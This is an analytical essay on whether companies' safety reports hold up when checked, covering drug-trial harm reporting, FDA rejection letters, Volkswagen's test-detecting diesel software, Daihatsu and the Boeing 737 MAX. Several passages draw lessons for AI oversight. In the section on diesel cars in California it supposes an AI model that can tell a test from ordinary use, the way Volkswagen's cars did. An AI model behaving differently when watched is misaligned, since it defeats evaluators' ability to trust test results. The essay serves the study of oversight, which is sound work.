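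The 64% figure doesn't show that companies hide two-thirds of the harm their drugs do. Journal articles are short, and many give only the most common side effects. If an article leaves out the same proportion of events from the drug group and the comparison group, the relative risk stays the same. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients on a drug fall ill, and 25 of 1,000 on placebo. If the article reports only 20 and 10 of these cases, the drug still appears to double the risk.

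Golder and colleagues examined 20 pooled analyses of side effects before and after adding unpublished data. The estimates seldom changed direction, but they became more precise in 15 of the analyses. An increase in risk became statistically significant in three cases and stopped being significant in one. Where researchers could compare published and unpublished trials directly, the two pointed in opposite directions in 8 of 24 comparisons, but the differences did not consistently favour the drug. Golder and colleagues warn against concluding that the missing data make no difference, since most of these side effects are rare and the estimates are imprecise even with the unpublished data.

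The 64% may also be too high. Most of the studies covered a single drug or class of drugs, and researchers who find a large mismatch are more likely to publish it than those who find none.

Leaving out the same proportion of cases from both groups still misleads readers about how common a harm is. In the example above, the drug makes an extra 25 patients in every 1,000 ill, but the article's figures imply an extra 10. A doctor weighing a modest benefit against that harm could easily make the wrong choice. The problem is worse in AI developers' reports, because a test of how often a model does something dangerous usually has no comparison group, so the missing cases don't cancel out.

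Registries report harms more completely than articles, probably because their forms have fields for specific numbers. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, one of the studies in Golder's review, compared 202 trials that had both a registry entry and an article. The registry entries gave all serious adverse events for each group in 99% of the trials, and the articles in 63%. The companies' full trial reports tended to contain more than the registry entries.

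### Vioxx and Study 329

Two famous trials show how harms can drop out of an article, though not how often it happens.

In 2000 the New England Journal of Medicine published a Merck-funded trial of the company's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib). About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. The article reported fewer serious stomach problems with Vioxx. It also gave heart attack rates of 0.4% for Vioxx (17 patients) and 0.1% for naproxen (4 patients), and suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. The article left out heart attacks in three more Vioxx patients. The FDA had all 20 cases, and they became public in early 2001. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after another trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

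In December 2005 the journal's editors published an expression of concern because at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks months before the article came out. The authors replied that these had happened after the cut-off date for counting heart problems. The editors objected that the trial had kept counting stomach problems for another month, so it was still recording the drug's main benefit after it had stopped recording its main harm.

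Including the three omitted cases raised the ratio of heart attacks between the two groups only from about 4 to 5. Readers of the article could already see that something was wrong, and the suggestion that naproxen explained the difference probably reassured them more than the omission did.

In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham (now GSK) tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 young people with depression. An article on the trial, published in 2001, implied that the drug was safe and effective for them. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical writing firm had drafted the article from a summary of the company's report, with limited input from the academics named as its authors. The company then sent it to doctors who were prescribing the drug to adolescents, a use the FDA had not approved. In 2004 the New York State attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that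 it had suppressed and misreported its trial data.

A reanalysis came out in 2015. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting* describes how the researchers obtained the original case report forms, which trial staff fill in for each patient, for 34% of the participants. They found that staff or analysts had filed some events under the wrong heading, such as "mood lability" when the patient's record pointed to suicidality. They concluded that the trial did not show that the drug was effective or safe.

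Comparing the article with the company's summary tables would not necessarily have exposed this, because the tables listed the events under a milder name. Finding them required the patients' own records. Such recoding takes judgement, and suspicious researchers may overstate harms just as company staff may understate them. The reanalysis also changed some counts in ways that did not go against the company. Of the 24 comparisons of particular kinds of side effect in Golder's review, the published version had more events in only three. All three come from this reanalysis, presumably because it moved events from one category to another.

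### Press releases and rejection letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter giving its reasons. Until 2025 it generally kept these letters confidential, and the public learned about a rejection from the company's press release, if there was one.

Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, and his colleagues compared the 61 letters that the agency's drug centre issued between August 2008 and June 2013 with the companies' press releases, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) reported. They broke the letters down into 687 separate statements of what was wrong, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. For 11 of the letters the company issued no press release, and for another 13 the release matched none of the FDA's reasons. The FDA asked for a new trial of safety or efficacy in 32 letters, and 19 of the companies mentioned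 it. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, which only one company disclosed.

The companies' claims were typically accurate. The 14% measures omission, and it probably exaggerates how little investors learned, because it gives each of the 687 statements equal weight. The average letter contained 11 statements, so a press release that included only the two that led to the drug's rejection would score 18%. The figures on deaths and new trials are more informative, because neither is a minor detail.

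Lurie's team at the FDA had a reason to want a low number. An agency task force had proposed in 2010 that the FDA publish the letters, and industry had objected that they contained confidential business information. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015), a post by two lawyers on a blog about FDA law, presented the study as the next step in the FDA's campaign to release the letters. But the comparison is simple enough that bias is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

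A second FDA study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), covers rejections at an earlier stage, when the FDA finds an application too deficient to review. Companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters, and 35 of the 644 reasons in them (5%). Some applicants may have had no outside shareholders to tell. Even so, companies in both studies disclosed a small fraction of the FDA's objections, and the FDA did not select either sample by how the companies had behaved.

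The FDA has since begun to publish the letters. Wicks and Butler (2025) note in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the 200 or so released in July 2025 were already public. In September 2025 the FDA released 89 more, for drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish future letters promptly.

The FDA has only partly kept that promise. It stopped publishing rejection letters in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug maker, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. It resumed in July, days after confirming the pause, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* (2026). By 12 November it seemed to have paused again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). It has since published at least two more letters,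 sent to Summit Therapeutics and Capricor, according to Hobbs's *Watchdog Wednesday* (2026).

The published letters should make it possible to repeat Lurie's comparison on newer rejections, but so far the evidence is anecdotal. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, the investment analyst Ritu Baral said she had not yet seen a formal quantitative analysis of what publication had changed. She had the impression that companies now disclose more, and one company, Disc Medicine, published its rejection letter along with its announcement. She also recalled a company that kept telling investors it didn't understand what the FDA wanted, although the letter and meeting minutes showed that the agency had been clear throughout. PharmaVoice reports discrepancies between what Corcept Therapeutics told investors about a rejection and what the FDA had written.

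Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies counted the reasons given in the letters and found that more than half of the rejections involved concerns about manufacturing, according to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*. The count does not measure candour, because it does not compare the letters with what the companies said. If a researcher made that comparison and found a higher match than Lurie's 14%, the result would be hard to interpret. Companies that expect the FDA to publish a letter have good reason to describe it accurately, so the result would show how they report when someone can check them.

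### Who posts results on time

Companies comply better than universities do with the duty to post trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in the Lancet in 2020 that 41% of the trials due had results submitted on time and 64% had them submitted at all. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and the US government, which are largely universities and hospitals. Sponsors that ran many trials complied far more often than those that ran few, which suggests that some of the failure comes from a lack of staff to do the paperwork.

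Reporting has probably improved a little since then. In the FDA's 2026 count, 29.6% of the trials had nothing posted, so about 70% had posted something. That count may not cover quite the same trials as the earlier figure, though, and it puts companies and universities together. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites an older study in which 29.5% of trials had disclosed no results four years after they finished, so little may have changed.

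Enforcement has been weak. Turner and colleagues noted in 2022 that the government could have collected over $5 billion in fines for late results but had not. Large companies post most of their results anyway, perhaps because journals and investors now expect it.

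## Cars tested on the road after makers certified them in the laboratory

Cars offer some of the clearest evidence on whether a company's figures hold up when someone else takes the measurements, because researchers can rent a car and test its exhaust. Outsiders can't afford to rerun a drug company's trials, so they usually need the regulator's files to check its results. Most of the evidence on cars concerns nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that help form smog and are hard to remove from diesel exhaust.

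### Three diesel cars in California

In late 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, asked for proposals to test diesel cars sold in the United States. Researchers at the European Commission had found that European diesels emitted, on average, four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. According to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It doesn't seem to have been looking for fraud. A team at West Virginia University won the contract, worth about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

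For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues rented two cars, got a third from a private owner and checked that none showed a fault. They put a portable exhaust analyser in each car and drove it over five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, including a motorway, city streets and a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the official test at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, where a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds while the car runs on rollers, called a dynamometer. The American limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile.

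| Car | NOx control | Official laboratory test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap that stores NOx | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea injection | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injection | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

Cars A and B were Volkswagens with the same 2.0-litre engine, though the team did not name them in its report. On the road they carried 150 to 180 kg more than the official test assumed, which would have raised their emissions somewhat. But the team started each road test with a warm engine, which usually emits less NOx than a cold one. Neither difference comes close to explaining a 35-fold excess.

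Car B also averaged six times the limit on a trip of about 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, though it emitted less than the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Car C, from a different maker, shows that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving. Its very high reading on the mountain road also shows that one such reading does not prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and warned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesels in general.

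American regulators could have repeated the official test for years without noticing that some cars behaved differently on the road. They did test cars that had been in use for some time, but in the laboratory and with the same driving schedules. The rules required road tests for heavy trucks but not for cars. A regulator who repeats a company's test exactly will catch invented numbers, but not a product that behaves differently during the test. AI evaluators face the same difficulty when a model can tell a test from ordinary use.

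### How the cars recognised the test

Volkswagen described the scheme in a statement of facts that it agreed with the Justice Department as part of its 2017 guilty plea. In 2006, while its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, their supervisors realised that they could not meet the strict new NOx limits with a car that enough Americans would buy. They had the engineers write software that recognised the published driving schedules used in the official tests. The car met the limit during a test, then switched to much weaker emission controls on the road.

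Audi, which Volkswagen owns, used a similar trick in its larger 3.0-litre engine. The car injected less urea solution into the exhaust on the road than in the test, so it could go further between services and needed a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot.

In 2012 parts of the exhaust system were failing in some customers' cars, and Volkswagen engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put more strain on the hardware. They changed the software so that each car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they also had the software check the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to new cars, and later to cars already on the road through a software update that it told customers and regulators would improve them.

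Several employees objected. In autumn 2006 engineers took their concerns to the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 two supervisors each told engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the software. Some employees objected again before a supervisor approved the steering-wheel check in April 2013. None of these objections reached American regulators.

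Regulators required the right information for certification. A maker had to describe and justify every component that could reduce the effect of the emission controls, and a company representative signed a statement with each application. Volkswagen left the software out of its applications. Its employees knew they would not get a certificate if they disclosed it, so the signature gave regulators a basis for prosecution later but did not protect them at the time.

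### What Volkswagen told regulators

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the West Virginia results in March 2014, about a year and a half before the company admitted the cause. Its engineers formed a task force, and supervisors decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. Volkswagen offered regulators software and hardware fixes. In an October 2014 presentation to CARB, its employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems for the high readings, and in December the company notified regulators of a voluntary recall.

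CARB kept running its own tests and asking more specific questions. American regulators' threat not to certify the 2016 models was decisive. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for concealing the device at a meeting with CARB. The next day an employee disobeyed his instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers and on the road. On 3 September a supervisor formally admitted that the device existed but pretended he had only just learned of it. Around the same time, employees destroyed documents.

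Volkswagen continued to make false statements after it was first caught. In March 2015 Audi had told CARB that its 3.0-litre cars did not have the emissions problem, and CARB approved the 2016 models the following day. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company over those cars on 2 November, Volkswagen publicly denied that their software altered emissions in a forbidden way. Audi conceded 17 days later that the software did contain a defeat device. The November denial damages Volkswagen's credibility more than the earlier ones because the company made it while regulators, journalists and prosecutors were already watching.

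The EPA's first notice of violation, on 18 September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars with the smaller engine, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The plea documents give a total of about 585,000 cars, including those with the larger engine. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the cars' emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen reportedly put the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service.

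Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, and to accept an independent monitor, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees. The EPA had already sued Volkswagen over defeat devices in 1973, and the company paid a $120,000 fine, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Volkswagen Emissions Defeat Devices Violate EPA Emissions Rules* (2015). That fine was small for a large carmaker and evidently did not deter the people who approved the 2006 design.

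### Road tests of other makers

Like other scandals, Volkswagen's case alone can't show how common such devices were. The wider road tests are more useful, although their cars were not random samples either. In October 2014, almost a year before the scandal broke, ICCT (2014) pooled road tests of 15 diesel cars, including the three from California, covering 97 trips and about 6,400 km. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the NOx limit. Most of the European data came from organisations that were helping the European Commission design a road test, so the ICCT did not choose most of the cars itself.

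Governments ran larger test programmes after the scandal. The British transport department tested 37 popular diesel models in 2016, and on the road they averaged about six times the laboratory limit. It found no test-detecting software outside the Volkswagen group. The German authorities tested 53 models and doubted the makers' explanations for 22 of them. In most of those cases the makers had set the emission controls to work less well outside a certain temperature range, and they agreed to recall about 630,000 cars. A French commission tested about 86 cars and also found that several makers' models far exceeded the limit, but it did not prove that any maker besides Volkswagen had used software to detect the test.

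The governments' figures depend on how much suspicion officials required before counting a car. When the ICCT later reassessed the official tests under a wider legal definition of a defeat device, it counted many more suspicious cars than the governments had. The governments did not necessarily hide anything, because road emissions alone can't distinguish a car that detects the test from one whose emission controls work poorly in cold weather, and most government testers had no access to the source code.

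Every car in these programmes had an official certificate. If cars with low and high road emissions both pass the laboratory test, a pass is almost no evidence that a car meets the limit on the road (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). A pass did show that the engine and its emission controls could meet the limit under some conditions, but most buyers probably thought it meant more than that.

Outside testers can have interests too. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, describes West Virginia University's later tests of five Fiat Chrysler diesels, all Jeep Grand Cherokees or Ram 1500 pickups. The company replied, in a statement published by Automotive Testing Technology International, that a law firm preparing to sue it had apparently commissioned some of the testing. It added that the university had refused to discuss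 its methods, and that road results could not be compared with laboratory results. These objections were reasonable, but they didn't settle whether the cars were clean. In 2022 the company's American arm pleaded guilty to conspiring to mislead regulators and customers about the emissions of these models.

### Tuning a car to a known test

A maker can legally do well on an official test by designing the car for the conditions of that test. The European test of the time was gentle. Thompson and colleagues compared the official driving schedules with their five Californian routes, partly by the average mechanical power per kilogram that a car needs to speed up and climb hills. The European schedule required 1.04 watts per kilogram, the main American schedule 1.65, and the road routes between 2.24 and 3.93. The Americans also added a schedule for fast, aggressive driving, which required 4.55.

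An engineer who wants to pass the European test therefore has to control NOx under light loads, but can save money or fuel by controlling it less under heavy ones. Emission controls can also weaken in cold weather without affecting the result, because the main American laboratory test takes place at 20 to 30°C and the European range was much the same. Makers say these settings protect the engine, which is sometimes true. Tuning a car to the test in this way is similar to a drug company choosing a weak rival drug for its trial.

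Whether this kind of tuning counts as a defeat device depends on the law. In the United States, a component is a defeat device if it reduces the effect of the emission controls in normal driving without an accepted justification, such as protecting the engine from damage, even if the car does not recognise the test. Makers must also disclose any component that reduces the controls' effect, and hiding one is an offence in itself. ICCT (2016) compares this with the European rules, which define a defeat device directly, without a separate category of components that makers must declare. The EU's highest court has since read those rules broadly, and held that controls that work fully only in a narrow temperature range can be illegal.

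### The English ruling of 2026

An English court had to decide the same question for several makers at once. About 1.6 million people joined the diesel claims, which Fountain Court Chambers' *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx emissions litigation* (2026) describes as the largest group action in English legal history. They alleged that almost every diesel built to the Euro 5 and Euro 6b standards, which applied to new cars from about 2009 to 2016, had an illegal defeat device, according to One Essex Court's *Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026). The trial covered 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The defendants in the wider litigation also include Volkswagen and Porsche, according to the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026).

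On 10 July 2026 the judge, Sara Cockerill, rejected most of the claims. She held that a defeat device must detect the test, and that its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better in the test than on the road. Weak controls in cold weather do not meet this definition. According to Solicitors Journal's *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (2026), she found devices in three of the 20 vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models. She found none in the Fords, Renaults or Nissans.

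The Mercedes finding is weaker than it sounds. It concerned a setting for engine coolant temperature, which Mercedes removed in an update in December 2015. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reported the judge as saying that the setting did not make the emission controls less effective. The Peugeot-Citroën finding concerned how some Euro 5 cars injected fuel. Both companies disputed the findings against them.

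Three of the 20 vehicles is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38% if the vehicles were a random sample. It is unclear whether they were, because Reuters' *Un tribunal britannique refuse d'autoriser l'appel* says they were randomly selected, while Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) says the two sides agreed on them. The estimate covers only five makers and leaves out Volkswagen, the one already known to have cheated. It also reflects only what claimants could prove in court, and the makers may have done more.

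The trial has a big advantage over road tests because the experts could examine how the cars' controls worked. That is closer to reading a drug company's file at the FDA than to measuring a car from outside. The parties filed 10,000 pages of expert reports, and evidence from inside the cars allowed the court to distinguish test-detecting devices from poor performance on the road. Duane Morris' *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings* describes how, before the trial, another judge refused to let the makers keep their emission-control settings out of the public court documents.

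Accounts of the ruling disagree about how much its narrow definition mattered. Jervis's *Carmakers win Dieselgate 2.0* reports that a wider definition would have caught many more cars. But Air Quality News' *Set back for Mums for Lungs in Dieselgate battle* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that most of the allegations would still fail under an alternative approach, and her own words are better evidence than a journalist's summary. She also held that makers have no duty to meet the limits outside the test cycle, so under English law a car could emit several times the limit on the road and still be lawful.

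The claimants' lawyers at Leigh Day (2026) think the ruling puts Great Britain at odds with much of Europe. On 8 October 2026 the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026), so they would have to ask the Court of Appeal for it. The court still has to decide what the successful claimants are owed, if anything. Mercedes has told a London court that its customers lost nothing, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*.

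The rate of cheating among diesel makers therefore depends heavily on what is counted, even for the same kinds of cars. A large majority of cars exceeded the limit on the road. In the German tests, the makers of about four in ten cars had no convincing explanation. Among makers other than Volkswagen, about one in seven cars was proved in an English court to have detected the test. The first count matters most for people breathing the exhaust, and the last for judging whether companies lie.

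### The gap in carbon dioxide figures

Official figures have also understated cars' carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions and fuel consumption on the road. The ICCT compared official CO2 figures for European cars with the fuel use that drivers and leasing companies recorded. Real emissions were about 9% higher than the official figures for cars from 2001, and about 40% higher for those from the mid-2010s.

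Most of that can be explained without defeat devices. Governments had begun to tax cars and fine makers according to official CO2 figures, which gave makers more reason to exploit the test's loose rules, for example by preparing the test car to roll more easily than an ordinary one. Cars on the road also became more efficient, but by much less than the official figures implied. Any test whose results affect money or prestige can become less accurate in the same way, even if it was roughly right before people started to optimise for it.

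The investigation of Volkswagen's diesels led American regulators to examine the group's petrol cars too, and they found software that managed the transmissions of some of them in a way that improved the test result. According to EPA (2019), the company had to correct the fuel-economy labels on several 2013 to 2017 models and give up greenhouse-gas credits for the emissions it had under-reported.

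Since September 2017, European law has required road tests for NOx in the approval of new types of car. Makers could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, an acknowledgement that the old limit had not reflected ordinary driving. The CO2 figure still comes from a laboratory, but a more demanding test replaced the old one at the same time. Newer cars also carry meters that record their fuel use, and the European Commission collects the readings. For cars registered in 2021, real CO2 emissions were about 24% above the official figure for petrol cars and 18% above for diesels. For plug-in hybrids they were about three and a half times the official figure, which was based on owners charging them far more often than they did.

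The gap for conventional cars therefore fell by roughly half after the reform. Road testing as such can't be credited with this, because the road test does not set the CO2 figure, and the two gaps were calculated by different methods. The ICCT has also found signs that the gap under the new test is widening again. The plug-in hybrid figure shows that a maker can follow the official procedure exactly and still report something far from the truth if the procedure makes a bad assumption about how people will use the product.

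### Daihatsu's false safety tests

At Daihatsu, a Japanese carmaker owned by Toyota, most of the false reports concerned cars that turned out to meet the rules, whereas Volkswagen's had hidden cars that broke them. In December 2023 a committee of outside investigators reported 174 irregularities in Daihatsu's certification tests, across 64 models, some of which Toyota and other companies sold under their own names. In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's own sensor, and in others they had entered false data. The committee blamed development schedules that were too tight to allow for a failed test.

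Daihatsu stopped shipping all its cars and repeated the tests, and Japan's transport ministry ran its own checks. The ministry withdrew its approval of three small truck models over the airbag tests, and by April 2024 it had cleared the other models still in production. The retests raised one real concern, that the doors of one model might not unlock after a side collision, and Daihatsu recalled that model.

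Staff at Daihatsu seem to have falsified tests mainly to save time, because they expected the cars to pass anyway. Volkswagen's engineers cheated because they knew their cars would fail. Both companies' reports were worthless as evidence, because they would have shown a pass whatever the car was like. A reader therefore has to start from the share of similar cars that meet the safety standard. If that share is 95%, a car with a fabricated test still has about a 95% chance of meeting the standard, unless the reason for the fabrication suggests otherwise. It did for Volkswagen's diesels, since the engineers had a failing result to hide.

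## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the maker's own staff

American regulators relied on Volkswagen to test its own diesels, but they issued the certificates themselves. Under delegated certification, aviation regulators also let manufacturers' staff grant some approvals. This arrangement got little public attention until two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

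The longest account of what went wrong is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records. It is harsher than some of the other accounts, which come from the Transportation Department's inspector general, Indonesia's accident investigators, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators.

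### How Boeing employees acted for the FAA

Until 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers at manufacturers to act on its behalf, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. One engineer who worked under that system told the Seattle Times that he and his colleagues knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which gives the authority to the company instead. Experienced companies such as Boeing appoint their own representatives with little FAA involvement.

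Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorized representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 24 engineers by JATR's count and 23 by the inspector general's, or one for every 60-odd representatives. These engineers also had their own certification work, and JATR found that only six of the 24 were senior.

The new programme also put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA. The FAA had wanted this, partly to reduce the number of questions its specialists had to answer. But representatives could then contact the FAA office directly only on technical points about how to show compliance, and JATR concluded that this prevented them from raising concerns freely. Evaluators placed inside AI companies will face the same question of whom they may talk to.

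The FAA knew about the conflict of interest before it certified the MAX. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing for an initial $12 million. The settlement required the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit to stop advocating for the company, which suggests they had been doing so.

### What the 96% figure counts

News reports often say that Boeing certified 96% of its own work. The figure seems to come from a July 2019 New York Times article, in which an FAA official said the agency was letting the company certify that share by 2018. The inspector general later reported, using FAA data, that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

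Neither figure describes the MAX, which the FAA had certified in March 2017. They also count activities regardless of importance, so a routine check on a cabin fitting may count as much as the approval of flight-control software.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. JATR counted certification plans, which set out how a company will show that its design complies. It found that the FAA initially let Boeing accept about 40% of them and later handed over more. JATR did not think this was common at other manufacturers, though it hadn't examined them exhaustively.

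The share of work delegated can rise for good reason. The programme was meant to let the FAA delegate well-understood, low-risk work and concentrate on what was new or critical, so the agency might reasonably delegate more once it was satisfied on the difficult points. But here the FAA also delegated the safety documents for the software that caused the crashes, after first keeping responsibility for them.

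### How MCAS came to depend on one sensor

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It put larger engines on a design the FAA had first certified in 1967, and their size and position changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing corrected for this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

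Boeing intended the first version of MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that this version could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees, and that it needed a reading of the forces on the aircraft as well as the angle reading before it acted. In March 2016 the two managers in charge of the MAX approved a redesign, because the aircraft also needed help at low speed to meet the FAA's rules on stalling. The limit rose to about 2.5 degrees, and the software no longer needed the force reading at low speed. The aircraft had two angle sensors but MCAS used only one, so one faulty sensor could now set it off. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots corrected the aircraft.

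Some Boeing staff raised concerns about MCAS. In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, the engineers responsible were told of another concern. They decided the software violated no requirement and made minor adjustments.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and did not require a second sensor. This classification relied on pilots quickly recognising and countering the problem. Federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's own documents described a response that slow as potentially catastrophic.

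One pilot in one simulator session is weak evidence about pilots in general, but it was a good reason to test more of them. Boeing kept its assumption. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, also found that Boeing had triggered MCAS in the simulator without simulating the false sensor reading that would trigger it in practice, so the test pilots didn't face the other alarms that such a reading would set off.

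Boeing also did not revise the affected certification plans after the redesign. In December 2018, after the first crash, it acknowledged to the FAA that it had run several tests only on the weaker version of MCAS.

The day before the Lion Air crash in Indonesia, a mechanic replaced an angle sensor on the aircraft with one that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, another crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. In Ethiopia, a false reading triggered MCAS four times in a six-minute flight.

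The crew of the flight that landed safely survived the fault, as Boeing had assumed a crew could, but they needed the help of a third pilot, and most flights don't carry one.

### What the FAA was told

The House committee found several points on which Boeing staff knew something that all or part of the FAA did not.

| What Boeing knew | When | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| A test pilot needed over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS | 2012 | Boeing's representatives did not pass it on, and no rule required them to |
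| Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system | 2013 | The committee found no evidence that anyone told it |
| The redesign made MCAS more powerful | March 2016 | Its flight-test staff knew, but the offices for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing did not |
| A representative doubted that pilots could cope with repeated activation | June 2016 | Nobody passed the concern on |
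| An alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors did not work on most MAXs | 2017 | The representative who knew did not report it, and Boeing kept delivering the aircraft |

Boeing had a commercial reason to play MCAS down. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the training turned out to be required. According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's lawyers later told the committee that the meeting had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the minutes, Boeing would use the name internally and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the older system. An authorized representative agreed with this plan.

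Hours after the managers approved the redesign in March 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA's pilot-training office to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The office agreed, knowing only about the weaker version. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the two events, though the timing looks like concealment. Eight months later Forkner told a colleague that he had just discovered MCAS operating at low speeds, and had therefore unknowingly lied to the regulators. If he meant it, his original request was an honest mistake, and any deception began when he failed to correct it.

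### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the members of its delegated unit, and over 520 took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four-fifths of those who perceived such pressure had encountered it more than once.

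Probably only about a third of the unit answered the survey, if the unit was as large in 2016 as it was later, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer. But even if nobody else had felt pressure, the roughly 200 who did would be about 13% of 1,500 representatives.

The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role, which differ from a manager demanding a signature on an unsafe part. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. That is encouraging, but many of them may still have been afraid to report it. The two top managers on the MAX knew about the survey and told the committee that they did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

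In a survey of FAA safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents from the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure, for example from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied. Of all respondents, 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49% expected that nobody would address them.

### Withheld information, honest error and weak oversight

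Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, summarised the House committee's findings as failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and significant errors in government oversight. A check that catches one of these kinds of failure may miss the others.

The strongest evidence that Boeing withheld information concerns the sensor alert and the description of MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing also admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training office about the software. The undisclosed ten-second test result is a less clear case, because the committee called Boeing's silence inexcusable but accepted that it had no legal duty to disclose the result.

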